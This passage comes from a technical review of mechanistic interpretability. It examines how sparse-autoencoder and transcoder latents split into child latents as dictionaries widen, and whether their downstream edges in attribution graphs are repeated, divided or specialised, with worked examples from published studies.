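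All three children promote plausible base64 tokens, such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". The letter latent and the digit latent promote largely the same set, except that the digit latent has much lower weights for tokens made of digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would merge an adjacent 8 and 9 into the single token "89", so a single-digit token is hardly ever followed by another digit.

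In this family, most edges are repeated and the edges to digits are specialised. The specialised edges are fewer, but they matter disproportionately. As a made-up example, suppose that letters account for 80% of the parent's activity, and that the weight on some digit token is 2 for the letter child and −1 for the digit child. The parent's weight would be about 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so the parent would wrongly promote a second digit straight after a first one.

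The ASCII latent is harder to classify. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, and an ASCII byte always starts with a zero bit, so the first character of each group of four can take only 32 of the 64 possible values. This makes the continuation of encoded ASCII text more predictable than that of random base64, so a specialised edge would be useful there. Bricken and colleagues explain what makes this latent fire, but they don't name any tokens that it promotes more than its siblings do, or say how often it fires on the same token as the letter latent. Without knowing how often the two fire together, we can't tell whether the edges they share are repeated or divided.

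### Children with different predictions

Other families in the same model look quite different. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and its strongest edges go to generic nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has narrower versions of this latent. The one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

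The strongest of these edges are specialised. The weaker ones may overlap a lot, since all of these latents have to promote nouns and adjectives over verbs, but a list of the strongest tokens wouldn't show this. The step in width is also larger here (32-fold, against 8-fold for base64), so we can't tell from the two examples whether base64 children are unusually alike or an 8-fold step is too small to separate siblings. Bricken and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations, so neither can be used to estimate how common repeated edges are.

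The letter P is a more extreme case. Narrow dictionaries contain latents that fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Such a latent is strange, because the model could get the same effect without an MLP by learning which tokens tend to follow "P". In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that fire on "P" in different contexts and affect the output differently. Their explanation is that the narrow dictionary couldn't distinguish these contexts. The narrow latent is the parent here, and its edges are an average over contexts. Averaging removes the context-dependent effects that the MLP is there to compute, so an analyst who looked only at the parent's edges would conclude that the latent is pointless.

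Correlating a parent's whole list of token weights with each child's is a poor measure of their similarity, because most of the list is noise, as the two "pone" latents showed. Bricken and colleagues instead multiply a latent's activation at each position by its weight on the token that comes next. By this measure, latents that fire on the same inputs mostly help predict the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues compare latents from different models, but the measure would work equally well for a parent and its children.

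They also conjecture that siblings end up with similar decoder vectors because they share downstream edges. Suppose a model has several features that fire on full stops in different contexts. All of them should promote tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter, and the easiest way to do that is to produce similar activations in the MLP's neurons. If this is right, close siblings should normally have repeated edges. The base64 family fits this well, but the mathematical family fits only if its members share many of the weaker edges that a list of top tokens leaves out.

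### Families that are not trees

Bricken and colleagues drew the mathematical and physical families as graphs across three widths. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on the tokens where the second fires. They connected the pair if the larger value was above about 0.4. The overlap measure described earlier falls below 0.5 for a rare child even when the split is perfect. This method avoids that problem because, in a perfect split, the child's activations match the parent's on the tokens where the child fires, so the larger value is 1 however rare the child is.

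The resulting graph was more complicated than a tree because latents both split and merged from one width to the next, and a latent in a wide dictionary could have several parents. The edges of such a latent are a mixture of its parents' edges, so one parent's list of edges is the wrong baseline for them.

The word "family" goes back at least to this work, in which Bricken and colleagues used it informally for the groups of related latents that appear as a dictionary grows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the idea a precise form. They connect a latent in a narrow SAE to a latent in a wider one if the cosine between their decoder vectors exceeds a cut-off, and each connected group counts as a latent family. (Zhang and colleagues use "feature family" for latents that fire together, which is a different thing.)

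We can infer little about latents' edges from their membership of such a family. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the cut-off for cosine similarity is 0.7. If two children are at right angles and the parent is their normalised mean, the parent has a cosine of 0.707 with each. All three then belong to one family, although the two children need not share any edges. Leask and colleagues tested their families by how well the latents reconstruct the model's activations, and did not measure the latents' downstream effects. The base64 children are therefore a rare case in which researchers compared the output tokens of a family.

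### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a much bigger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. Many of these latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The dead share was roughly 2%, 35% and 65%, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents.

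*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a latent for San Francisco in the smallest of these dictionaries becomes two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This matches the growth in live latents fairly closely, although one example can't establish a rule. The wider dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among nearby latents in the smallest one, so some of their extra capacity goes to new concepts.

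To find such groups, Templeton and colleagues looked at a latent's neighbourhood, the latents whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they found latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. Closeness between decoder vectors therefore roughly tracks closeness in meaning, but it doesn't directly show what later layers do with the eleven San Francisco latents.

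Templeton and colleagues studied downstream effects but did not compare them across widths. For a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they set each active latent to zero in turn and recorded how far the score of "Sacramento" fell relative to that of "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects, all from the smallest dictionary, represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Repeating the experiment with the largest dictionary would have shown whether the California latent's effect passes to one child, several or all of them, but the published case studies don't include this. Even that experiment would have measured total effects through all routes in the later layers rather than direct edges.

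Some of their observations do suggest that related latents in a wide dictionary contribute to the same downstream effects. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the largest dictionary represent the Golden Gate Bridge, the word "bridge" in various languages, phrases that contain "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. If several of these latents promote the same continuation, the edge to that continuation is divided among them.

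Steering experiments are also consistent with splitting making individual latents weaker. To change Claude's behaviour in an interesting way, Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a latent well beyond the highest activation seen in the data, for example to ten times its maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They suspect this is because a latent normally fires along with several others of related meaning, while they changed only one. If five latents each supply a fifth of an effect, one alone needs five times its usual activation to produce the whole effect. However, the large values could also be explained by the need to override a context in which the latent would normally be inactive. Latents from the smallest dictionary needed large multiples as well, typically three to five times their maximum in the published examples. The concepts differ between the dictionaries, so we can't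 tell from these numbers whether splitting makes individual latents weaker.

The Sonnet dictionaries also give some evidence about the order in which children appear. Templeton and colleagues checked whether each dictionary had a latent for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had a 50% chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Common concepts therefore get their own latents in smaller dictionaries than rare ones do. If the same holds within a family, the parent loses its children gradually as width increases. At some intermediate width it would lose its most common child and keep the rest, and its decoder vector and all its edges would shift towards the rarer children. The "same" parent may therefore have different edges at two different widths, even before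 it has finished splitting.

### Swapping latents between dictionaries

None of this shows whether a set of children replaces its parent. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one and measuring the change in reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

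If adding a latent from the wider SAE to the narrow one lowers the error, it contributes something the narrow SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, the narrow SAE already represents that information, and the stitched SAE now writes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its parents in the narrow SAE. Because testing every combination would take too long, they classify latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow SAE. For GPT-2, latents below 0.7 count as novel.

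An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the detailed counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

| Highest cosine with a latent in the narrow SAE | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The cut-off is a reliable test for new information, since 96% of the latents below it lowered the error. It is a much less reliable test for children, because 281 of the 879 latents above it (32%) also lowered the error and so contain something that their supposed parents don't. By the earlier algebra, that extra part of the decoder vector produces extra edges wherever a later latent responds to it. Anyone who treats these latents as copies of the parent would miss those edges.

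The next step is to replace a group of parents with their children. Leask and colleagues found that these swaps improved reconstruction on average and lowered the number of active latents. Bussmann and Leask had reported that most individual swaps made reconstruction slightly worse. The two findings are compatible if a minority of swaps bring large improvements.

Swapping gives information only about the total of the edges. Suppose the parents write $p$ into the residual stream on some input, and their children write $q$. For a target whose encoder vector has length 1, the total attribution along the direct route changes by at most the length of $q - p$. Apart from a small adjustment to the bias, $q - p$ is the difference between the reconstruction errors before and after the swap. If both errors are small, the children together must have nearly the same effect on every target as the parents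 had. But $q$ might come from one child or three, and from different children on different inputs. Stitching can't distinguish these cases because the reconstruction is the same in each.

Across the GPT-2 series, the average number of latents active on a token rises only from 35.2 to 43.9 while the dictionary width grows 128-fold, so most siblings must be inactive on any given token. A wider dictionary may have far more edges in total, but the number of source latents with edges in use on one token increases by only about a quarter.

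### Seven days and one parent

Bussmann and Leask's post also provides a check on the worked example's assumption that the parent is the mean of its children. A reader asked whether the children of a split latent are alternatives or tend to fire together, which determines whether edges are repeated or divided. In reply, one of the pair described a latent for weekdays in the 768-latent SAE. By 49,152 latents, it has split into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, alongside others that fire on several days. The parent seems to lie close to the mean of the single-day latents.

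This is a good example of how much a mean can hide. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which the activations that a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs for the days of the week form a closed loop. In an idealised version, the days sit evenly on a circle, and the decoder vector for day $k$ is

$$d_k = c + r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,u + \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,v\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6,$$

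where $c$ stands for weekdays in general and $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other and to $c$. A later latent that reads $c$ gets the same edge from every day. A later latent that reads $u$ gets edges of $r$ times 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62, which add up to zero. The parent, as the mean of the seven, has no edge to it at all. Yet a model that has to work out which day comes two days after Friday needs precisely this kind of edge. The real loop is irregular, so the cancellation would be incomplete in practice.

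A continuous loop also has no natural number of children, because a dictionary could keep adding latents at intermediate positions. Neighbouring latents would have nearly the same edges and latents on opposite sides of the loop would have opposite ones, so a family's edges could look repeated or specialised depending on which siblings an analyst compared. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how such multi-dimensional features affect what SAEs gain from additional latents.

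### Edges shared between families

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in wide SAEs have high cosine similarity to several latents in a narrower one. They illustrate this with a model that processes coloured shapes. A narrow SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so each coloured shape activates two latents. A wider one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so each coloured shape activates only one.

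Suppose each of the six narrow latents has five edges, all to different targets, for a total of 30. Each of the nine combined latents has ten edges, five from its colour and five from its shape, for a total of 90. Each original edge now appears three times, which adds no information. The graph of a single input still has ten edges, because one latent with ten edges has replaced two with five each.

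The three children of "blue" share the edges for blue, and each also has five edges that its two siblings lack. These are the edges for circles, squares and triangles, which the red and green latents also have. An analyst who looked only at the children of "blue" would think these edges were specialised.

To look for such shared parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE approximates each decoder vector as a sum of meta-latents, using about four of the 2,304 on average. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

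Because virtual weights are linear, a breakdown of the decoder vector is also a breakdown of every edge. If $\mu_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, $m_{ik}$ the amount of it in latent $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever is left over (with any constant offset included), then

$$V_{it} = \sum_k m_{ik}\,\langle \mu_k, e_t\rangle + \langle \varepsilon_i, e_t\rangle.$$

If the Germany direction has an edge to a later latent that promotes "Berlin", the Einstein latent and every other latent with a Germany part get a share of that edge. This share may not be visible in a latent's total edge if the latent's other parts push in the opposite direction.

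The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder vectors. For a typical decoder vector of length 1, the shared parts therefore have a length of roughly √0.555 = 0.74 and the remainder √0.445 = 0.67, so a latent's edge to a target that reads the remainder could be nearly as strong as its edge to one that reads the shared parts. The remainder may be private to each latent, or it may contain further shared directions that 2,304 meta-latents are too few to capture. It is also unknown whether later layers respond more to the shared parts or to the remainder, because Leask and colleagues judged the breakdown by reconstruction and by descriptions of when latents fire.

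They did find that the meta-latents closely resemble the ordinary latents of SAEs of similar width. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This suggests an easily tested prediction, that the edges of a latent in a wide dictionary should be approximately a weighted sum of the edges of about four latents in a narrow one, plus a remainder. If so, identifying a single parent for each latent would usually explain its edges only in part.

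### What a decoder cosine says about edges

Most of these studies identify children by the cosine between decoder vectors, so it is worth knowing how tightly a cosine constrains edges. Let the vectors all have length 1. If a parent and child have cosine $\rho$, and the parent's edge to some target is $a$, then the child's edge to the same target lies between

$$\rho a - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-a^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \rho a + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-a^2)}.$$

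This follows from splitting the child's decoder vector into a part along the parent's and a part perpendicular to it. The table gives the range for three cosines. The last two are the cut-offs Leask and colleagues use for GPT-2 and Gemma Scope.

| Cosine | Child's edge if the parent's is 0.5 | Child's edge if the parent's is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.62 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| 0.7 | −0.27 to 0.97 | −0.71 to 0.71 |
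| 0.4 | −0.59 to 0.99 | −0.92 to 0.92 |

At the 0.99 cut-off, the child has to keep roughly the parent's edge. At either cut-off, the child could have an edge almost twice the parent's, an edge with the opposite sign, or a strong edge where the parent has none.

These are worst cases. A target whose direction is otherwise random will almost never come close to them, because so many directions are available. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, with a cosine of 0.7 and a parent's edge of 0.5, the child's edge would typically be within about 0.02 of 0.35. If the targets pointed evenly in all directions, the correlation between the parent's and the child's lists of edges would equal the cosine. But the model's later layers were trained on the same text as the earlier ones, and some of their latents presumably respond to what distinguishes a comma from a full stop, so the cosine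 predicts the child's edges to those latents poorly.

The few published examples suggest that latents with high cosines promote similar output tokens. Bussmann and Leask show two latents, one from each of their two smallest SAEs, that have a cosine of 0.99, fire on the word "with" and promote similar tokens. In another experiment, they collected latents from several SAEs and retrained only the decoder vectors. Two of the retrained latents have cosines of just 0.73 and 0.74 with their originals, but the first still promotes largely the same tokens. Neither comparison involves a real split, and output tokens are only some of a latent's downstream targets. These SAEs sit before the last four layers of GPT-2 small, so a latent's effects through those layers don't appear in its list of promoted tokens.

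Decoder cosine also doesn't show when the child fires, which affects attributions. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and activation similarity needn't agree, but Leask and colleagues found them closely related (R² = 0.87) among pairs with a cosine above 0.5 in the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs. The wider of these SAEs has only twice as many latents as the other, so many of these pairs will be near-copies, and the relation could be weaker for a parent with eleven children.

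### Following one parent across widths

None of these studies follows a single parent's complete list of edges through a series of widths. The base64 case comes closest, with one parent, three children and a complete set of output tokens. But Bricken and colleagues describe the edges for only one increase in width, and they mainly compare the children with each other. Output tokens are convenient targets for such a study because they are the same at every width. If the targets were later latents, the researcher would have to keep the later dictionary fixed while widening the earlier one, or both ends of each edge would split at once.

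Gemma Scope's series of SAEs would suit this purpose, but the widest ones would need far more text because their latents fire less often. The share of tokens on which an average latent fires is the number of latents active per token divided by the width. In the GPT-2 series, this share falls from 4.6% at 768 latents to 0.045% at 98,304. The widest SAE in the Gemma Scope series is 32 times as wide as the narrowest. If about 80 latents were active per token in both, the average latent would fire on 0.49% of tokens in the narrowest and 0.015% in the widest. Observing 1,000 activations of such a latent would take about 200,000 tokens in the narrowest and 6.6 million in the widest.

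Rarity also affects corpus averages. By the conservation rule, if a parent splits into 32 equally common children that each keep a full copy of an edge, each copy has 1/32 of the parent's average attribution. A fixed cut-off on average attribution would then exclude all 32 copies, and the edge would seem to vanish as the dictionary widened.

The parent's own edges may also be wrong from the start. A narrow dictionary doesn't have enough latents for every concept, and training can reduce the error by mixing a missing concept into the latents that tend to occur with it. Researchers call this hedging. Suppose a narrow SAE has a latent that fires at strength 1 on semicolons, but has no latent for computer code. Let $f_1$ be the direction for semicolons and $f_2$ the direction for code, at right angles and each of length 1. The decoder vector with the lowest squared error is then

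$$d = f_1 + \big[P(\text{code}\mid\text{semicolon}) - P(\text{code}\mid\text{no semicolon})\big]\,f_2.$$

The second probability is subtracted because the SAE's bias already supplies the average amount of code found on other tokens. If 60% of semicolons and 5% of other tokens are in code, the decoder vector is $f_1 + 0.55f_2$. The semicolon latent therefore has an edge of 0.55 to any later latent that reads $f_2$, even when the semicolon is not in code. For a concept that is less common on semicolons than on other tokens, the difference in brackets would be negative and the latent would appear to suppress the concept.

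When a wider SAE gains a latent for code, the semicolon latent can lose its extra code component, and the edge moves to the new latent. This looks like a specialised edge passing from a parent to one of its children. Decoder cosine may not reveal the mistake. The old semicolon latent has a cosine of 0.48 with the new code latent, which is above the 0.4 cut-off for Gemma Scope, so the code latent would count as its child. A better test is where the new latent fires. A true child fires almost only on inputs that used to activate the parent, whereas the code latent also fires on brackets, variable names and everything else in a program.

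## Split latents in attribution graphs of single prompts

The comparisons across widths measured effects on output tokens or on reconstruction error, and provided little information about a latent's edges to later latents. Attribution graphs contain those edges. However, each covers only one prompt and one dictionary, so it can show sibling latents together but never a parent with its children.

### Building and pruning a graph

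To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues make a version of the model that is specific to one prompt. They replace each MLP's output with the CLT's approximation and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. They then add a constant at every layer and position to correct the CLT's errors. These constants make the new version's output exactly match the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

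The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the latents active at each position, the error corrections, and the most likely next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten). Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT doesn't explain them.

About a hundred latents are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes that matter most for the output. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along all paths is

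$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, suppose a latent directly supplies 10% of an output token's input. It also supplies 30% of the input to a second latent, which supplies 50% of the output token's input. The first latent's influence is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.25.

They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and the choice has a large effect. On a prompt about an invented International Advanced Security Group, a node threshold of 95% leaves 236 nodes, while a threshold of 80% leaves 55. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds the same kind of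 graph and lets users set both thresholds.

Pruning can make identical siblings look different. Suppose four nodes have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the influence. A threshold of 80% keeps the first two, since the third would bring the total to 90%. If the first node splits into four latents with identical edges and 10% each, the threshold keeps the 30% node, the 20% node and three of the five nodes tied at 10%, so at least one of the four children disappears. Someone who looked only at the pruned graph would wrongly conclude that a missing child lacks its siblings' edges.

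### Three latents for one word

The best-known example of siblings in a graph comes from a prompt about an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG" with 99% probability. In the graph, latents for each word have edges to latents that promote its first letter. The first-letter latents have edges to latents that promote "DA" and "DAG".

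Three latents are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but all three have positive attribution edges to the same downstream nodes. Ameisen and colleagues explain that only the initial D matters for this prompt, so they treat the three as a unit.

The interactive version of the graph gives the strengths of these edges. The table shows them for two targets, a latent that promotes "DA" within an acronym and one that promotes "DAG". It also shows the edges of three latents for the word "Group".

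| Source latent | Edge to "say DA" | Edge to "say DAG" |
|---|---|---|
| "digital", first | 0.098 | 0.032 |
| "Digital" | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| "digital", second | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| "group", layer 1 | −0.011 | 0.023 |
| "Group", layer 1 | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| "group", layer 2 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Two of the "digital" latents have the same label, and the table assumes that the stronger one is the same latent in both columns.

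The three "digital" latents connect to the same targets, but with very unequal strengths. The first supplies 61% of their combined edge to "say DA", the second 28% and the third 11%. Since all three fire on the same token, the edge is divided on this prompt. It would count as repeated if, on other prompts, only one of the three fired and the edge was about equally strong whichever one fired, but a graph of one prompt can't show whether that happens.

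A single prompt's attribution graph can show whether the latents have proportional edges. An attribution is an activation times a path weight, so the activation cancels when we divide a latent's edge to one target by its edge to the other. The ratios for the three latents are 3.1, 3.2 and 1.9. The first two latents could therefore be copies for these two targets. The third has a relatively stronger edge to "say DAG", and rounding is too small to explain the difference.

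This is the clearest published case of similar latents that share their downstream targets. It isn't a documented split, though, because Ameisen and colleagues don't identify a single "digital" latent in a smaller CLT that became these three. Edges also don't determine which latents are in the group. Another latent, for "digital" in compound nouns, is excluded even though it has edges of 0.016 and 0.005 to the same two targets. Its edge to "say DA" is nearly as strong as the third latent's, and the ratio of its two edges is closer to that of the first two latents. It may fire on a different token of the phrase.

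### What a supernode adds up

The three "digital" latents form a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues often find many latents with similar roles in one graph, and they think a single latent is often best understood as a partial contributor to one component of the model's mechanism. Researchers were already grouping latents before CLTs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how two models make verbs agree with their subjects in phrases such as "The girls that the teacher sees". They summarised graphs of 86 and 223 nodes as a few groups, such as detectors of a noun's number and latents that promote the matching verb form.

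The edge from a source supernode $S$ to a target supernode $T$ is

$$E(T,S) = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} x_t \sum_{s\in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} x_t},$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ and $x_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula adds up the edges of the source latents and takes a weighted average over the target latents. For divided edges, addition is the right operation. The "digital" supernode has an edge of 0.160 to the "say DA" latent in the table, which is the total effect of its three members.

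Addition also lets edges of opposite sign cancel. All three "Group" latents promote "DAG", with edges that total 0.043. The two in layer 1 have negative edges to "say DA", while the one in layer 2 has a positive edge. Adding these edges with their signs gives the supernode an edge of −0.009, which hides the positive contribution. Ameisen and colleagues say they generally want the members of a supernode to have downstream effects of the same sign, but their main example contains an exception.

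They also check supernodes by intervention. When they reverse the sign of every activation in the "Group" supernode, the probability of "DAG" falls from 99% to 1%, and "ADA" becomes the most likely output. This is good evidence that the group as a whole matters, but it doesn't show which members have which edges. Reversing the supernode that promotes an A as the second letter barely changes the output, and they had to set it to −5 times its original activation to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the supernode having only one latent and partly to that latent acting through the "say DA" latents.

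### Many latents that promote "during"

The "digital" latents all fire on one token of one prompt. In the "during" test, Ameisen and colleagues searched five CLTs, ranging from 300,000 to 30 million latents, for a latent that fires on all twelve of their prompts, and found none. A latent in the smallest CLT fires on six of the prompts. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" latents fire on only one prompt.

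Many narrow latents therefore have an edge to the same output token. The edge is repeated if only one of them fires at a time, and divided if several do. However, these latents were selected for the test because they promote "during", so they share this edge by definition. The finding is that there are many of them and that each covers only some contexts. Their other edges could be identical or completely different. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that each may represent a different kind of context in which one would say "during", in which case they could well have specialised edges to other targets.

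Also, a latent that fires on only one of the twelve prompts may still be fairly broad. Suppose a latent fires on a tenth of all contexts that call for "during", and the prompts are a random sample of these contexts. If it fires on at least one of the twelve prompts, it has about a 52% chance of firing on exactly one. The result for the largest CLT is roughly what we'd expect if each latent still covered about a tenth of the contexts.

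For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty as they made the CLT larger, because the number of active latents would otherwise have increased. A stronger penalty could by itself make latents fire in fewer contexts, so the drop in generality between sizes may be due partly to the penalty and not only to the width. They kept the penalty constant for the 18-layer model, so repeating the test on that model would separate the two effects.

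### Graphs from larger dictionaries

In the 18-layer model, the average number of active latents per token stayed roughly constant as the CLT grew from 300,000 to 10 million latents, and was 88 in the largest CLT. An unpruned graph of a given prompt should therefore have about as many latents at every CLT size. Splitting mainly makes graphs of different prompts harder to compare, because each prompt activates different members of a family of split latents.

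Larger CLTs explain more of each graph. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from latents or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter because it measures the share of whole paths to the output that start at the prompt rather than at an error node. Both scores improve substantially as CLTs get larger, but the gains diminish.

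Error nodes complicate comparisons between a parent latent and its children. In the "DAG" graph, the third-strongest input to the "say DA" latent is an error node, at 0.071. A larger CLT might represent part of that error with new latents, which would then have edges to "say DA". If one of these latents resembled an existing latent, it would look like a child that had gained a specialised edge, when that edge had previously belonged to the error node.

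Replacing per-layer transcoders with a CLT improves the scores more than increasing the size does. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", with 10 million latents each, per-layer transcoders have a replacement score of 0.37 and the CLT has 0.61. Their completeness scores are nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.80. The CLT also shortens the average path from prompt to output, from 3.7 steps to 2.3 on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With per-layer transcoders, the graph for that prompt contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. These latents sit in different layers and pass the same signal along, so they are not siblings from a split. Similar labels in a graph therefore don't prove splitting, especially when the graph comes from per-layer transcoders.

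The shorter paths may also be misleading. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other, but the CLT graph does not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, argues that the problem is systematic because the CLT's sparsity penalty favours solutions that skip intermediate steps. If so, two siblings could both appear to have a direct edge to an output token when their effects pass through different intermediate latents.

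Perturbation tests give another reason to be careful with large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both the original model and its prompt-specific version, and compared the results in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew with each layer. The direction of the response was only slightly less accurate for the largest CLTs, but its size could be badly wrong after several layers, and more so for larger CLTs. They suspect the fixed normalisation factors are the cause. The sign of an effect several layers downstream is therefore more reliable than its strength, but telling a repeated edge from a divided one depends on strength.

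### Why supernodes are weak evidence of redundancy

The many supernodes in published graphs are not good evidence that split latents have redundant edges, because analysts sometimes use edges to decide which latents to group. Ameisen and colleagues group some latents because they fire in similar contexts or promote similar tokens, and others because they have similar incoming or outgoing edges. In that last case, the similarity of the edges is a result of how the group was chosen and can't be counted as a finding.

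The latents grouped in a supernode have not always split from the same coarse feature. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains latents for the name "Michael", for Michael Jordan, for other celebrities, and for mixtures of unrelated concepts. One of these latents fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They are grouped only because of what they do on this prompt.

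Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form groups automatically, by clustering the latents' decoder vectors or the edges in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. If siblings always had matching edges and supernodes always consisted of siblings, clustering by edges should have worked well. Its failure suggests that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which from this result.

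Split latents are also more likely to have similar edges in a single prompt's graph because the graph includes only targets that are active on that prompt, and pruning removes those that matter little for the output. In the acronym example, the remaining targets mostly concern initial letters, and all "digital" latents share the letter D. A text that continues differently after "digital camera" and "digital signature" would activate other targets, and the three latents might then have quite different edges.

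Latents on the same token can have very different edges. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, for example, the token "36" activates some latents that represent its last digit and others that represent its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, the later latents for the last digit of the sum also weakened, while those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the latents for approximate size had the reverse effect. Grouping both kinds of latents into one supernode for "36" would hide this separation, which is the main structure of the calculation.

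Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can test a latent on every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled several arithmetic latents when they relied on example texts. They suspect that when they label latents for ordinary text, they group ones with distinct roles under broad labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request". If they are right, some of the apparent redundancy in their graphs comes from the labels.

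### Automatic grouping

Several groups of researchers have since tried to replace hand-made supernodes with a fixed procedure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, give every unit in a graph two profiles for each prompt. One records how much each prompt token contributes to the unit's activation, and the other how much the unit contributes to each likely output token. Let $u$ be the cosine similarity between two units' input profiles and $v$ that between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the two units is

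$$\frac{2uv}{u+v},$$

averaged over the prompts on which both appear in the graph. This is high only if both profiles match. With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.1$, it is just 0.18, and if the output profiles point in opposite directions it is zero.

Arora and colleagues chose this formula because they often saw units with similar inputs and opposing effects on the output. Units that look like siblings by their inputs can therefore have opposite edges, as the algebra allows. But their units are the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not latents from a sparse dictionary. Opposing pairs may be more common among neurons because neurons, unlike latents, can have negative activations. The output profile also covers all paths to the output that their attribution method traces, so it doesn't isolate direct edges.

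They compared clustering methods on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". With the formula above, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing effects on the output tokens. When they joined the two profiles end to end and applied standard clustering methods, the share was 10% to 23%. This difference overstates how often similar units have opposing effects, because the standard methods tended to put many units into one large cluster, which is bound to contain some opposing pairs.

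The silhouette score, which measures how well the groups separate, is more informative. It ranges from −1 to 1 and compares a unit's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. The recommended method scores only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. On these prompts, similarity between units appears to be a matter of degree, so replacing a group with a single node always discards some differences among its units.

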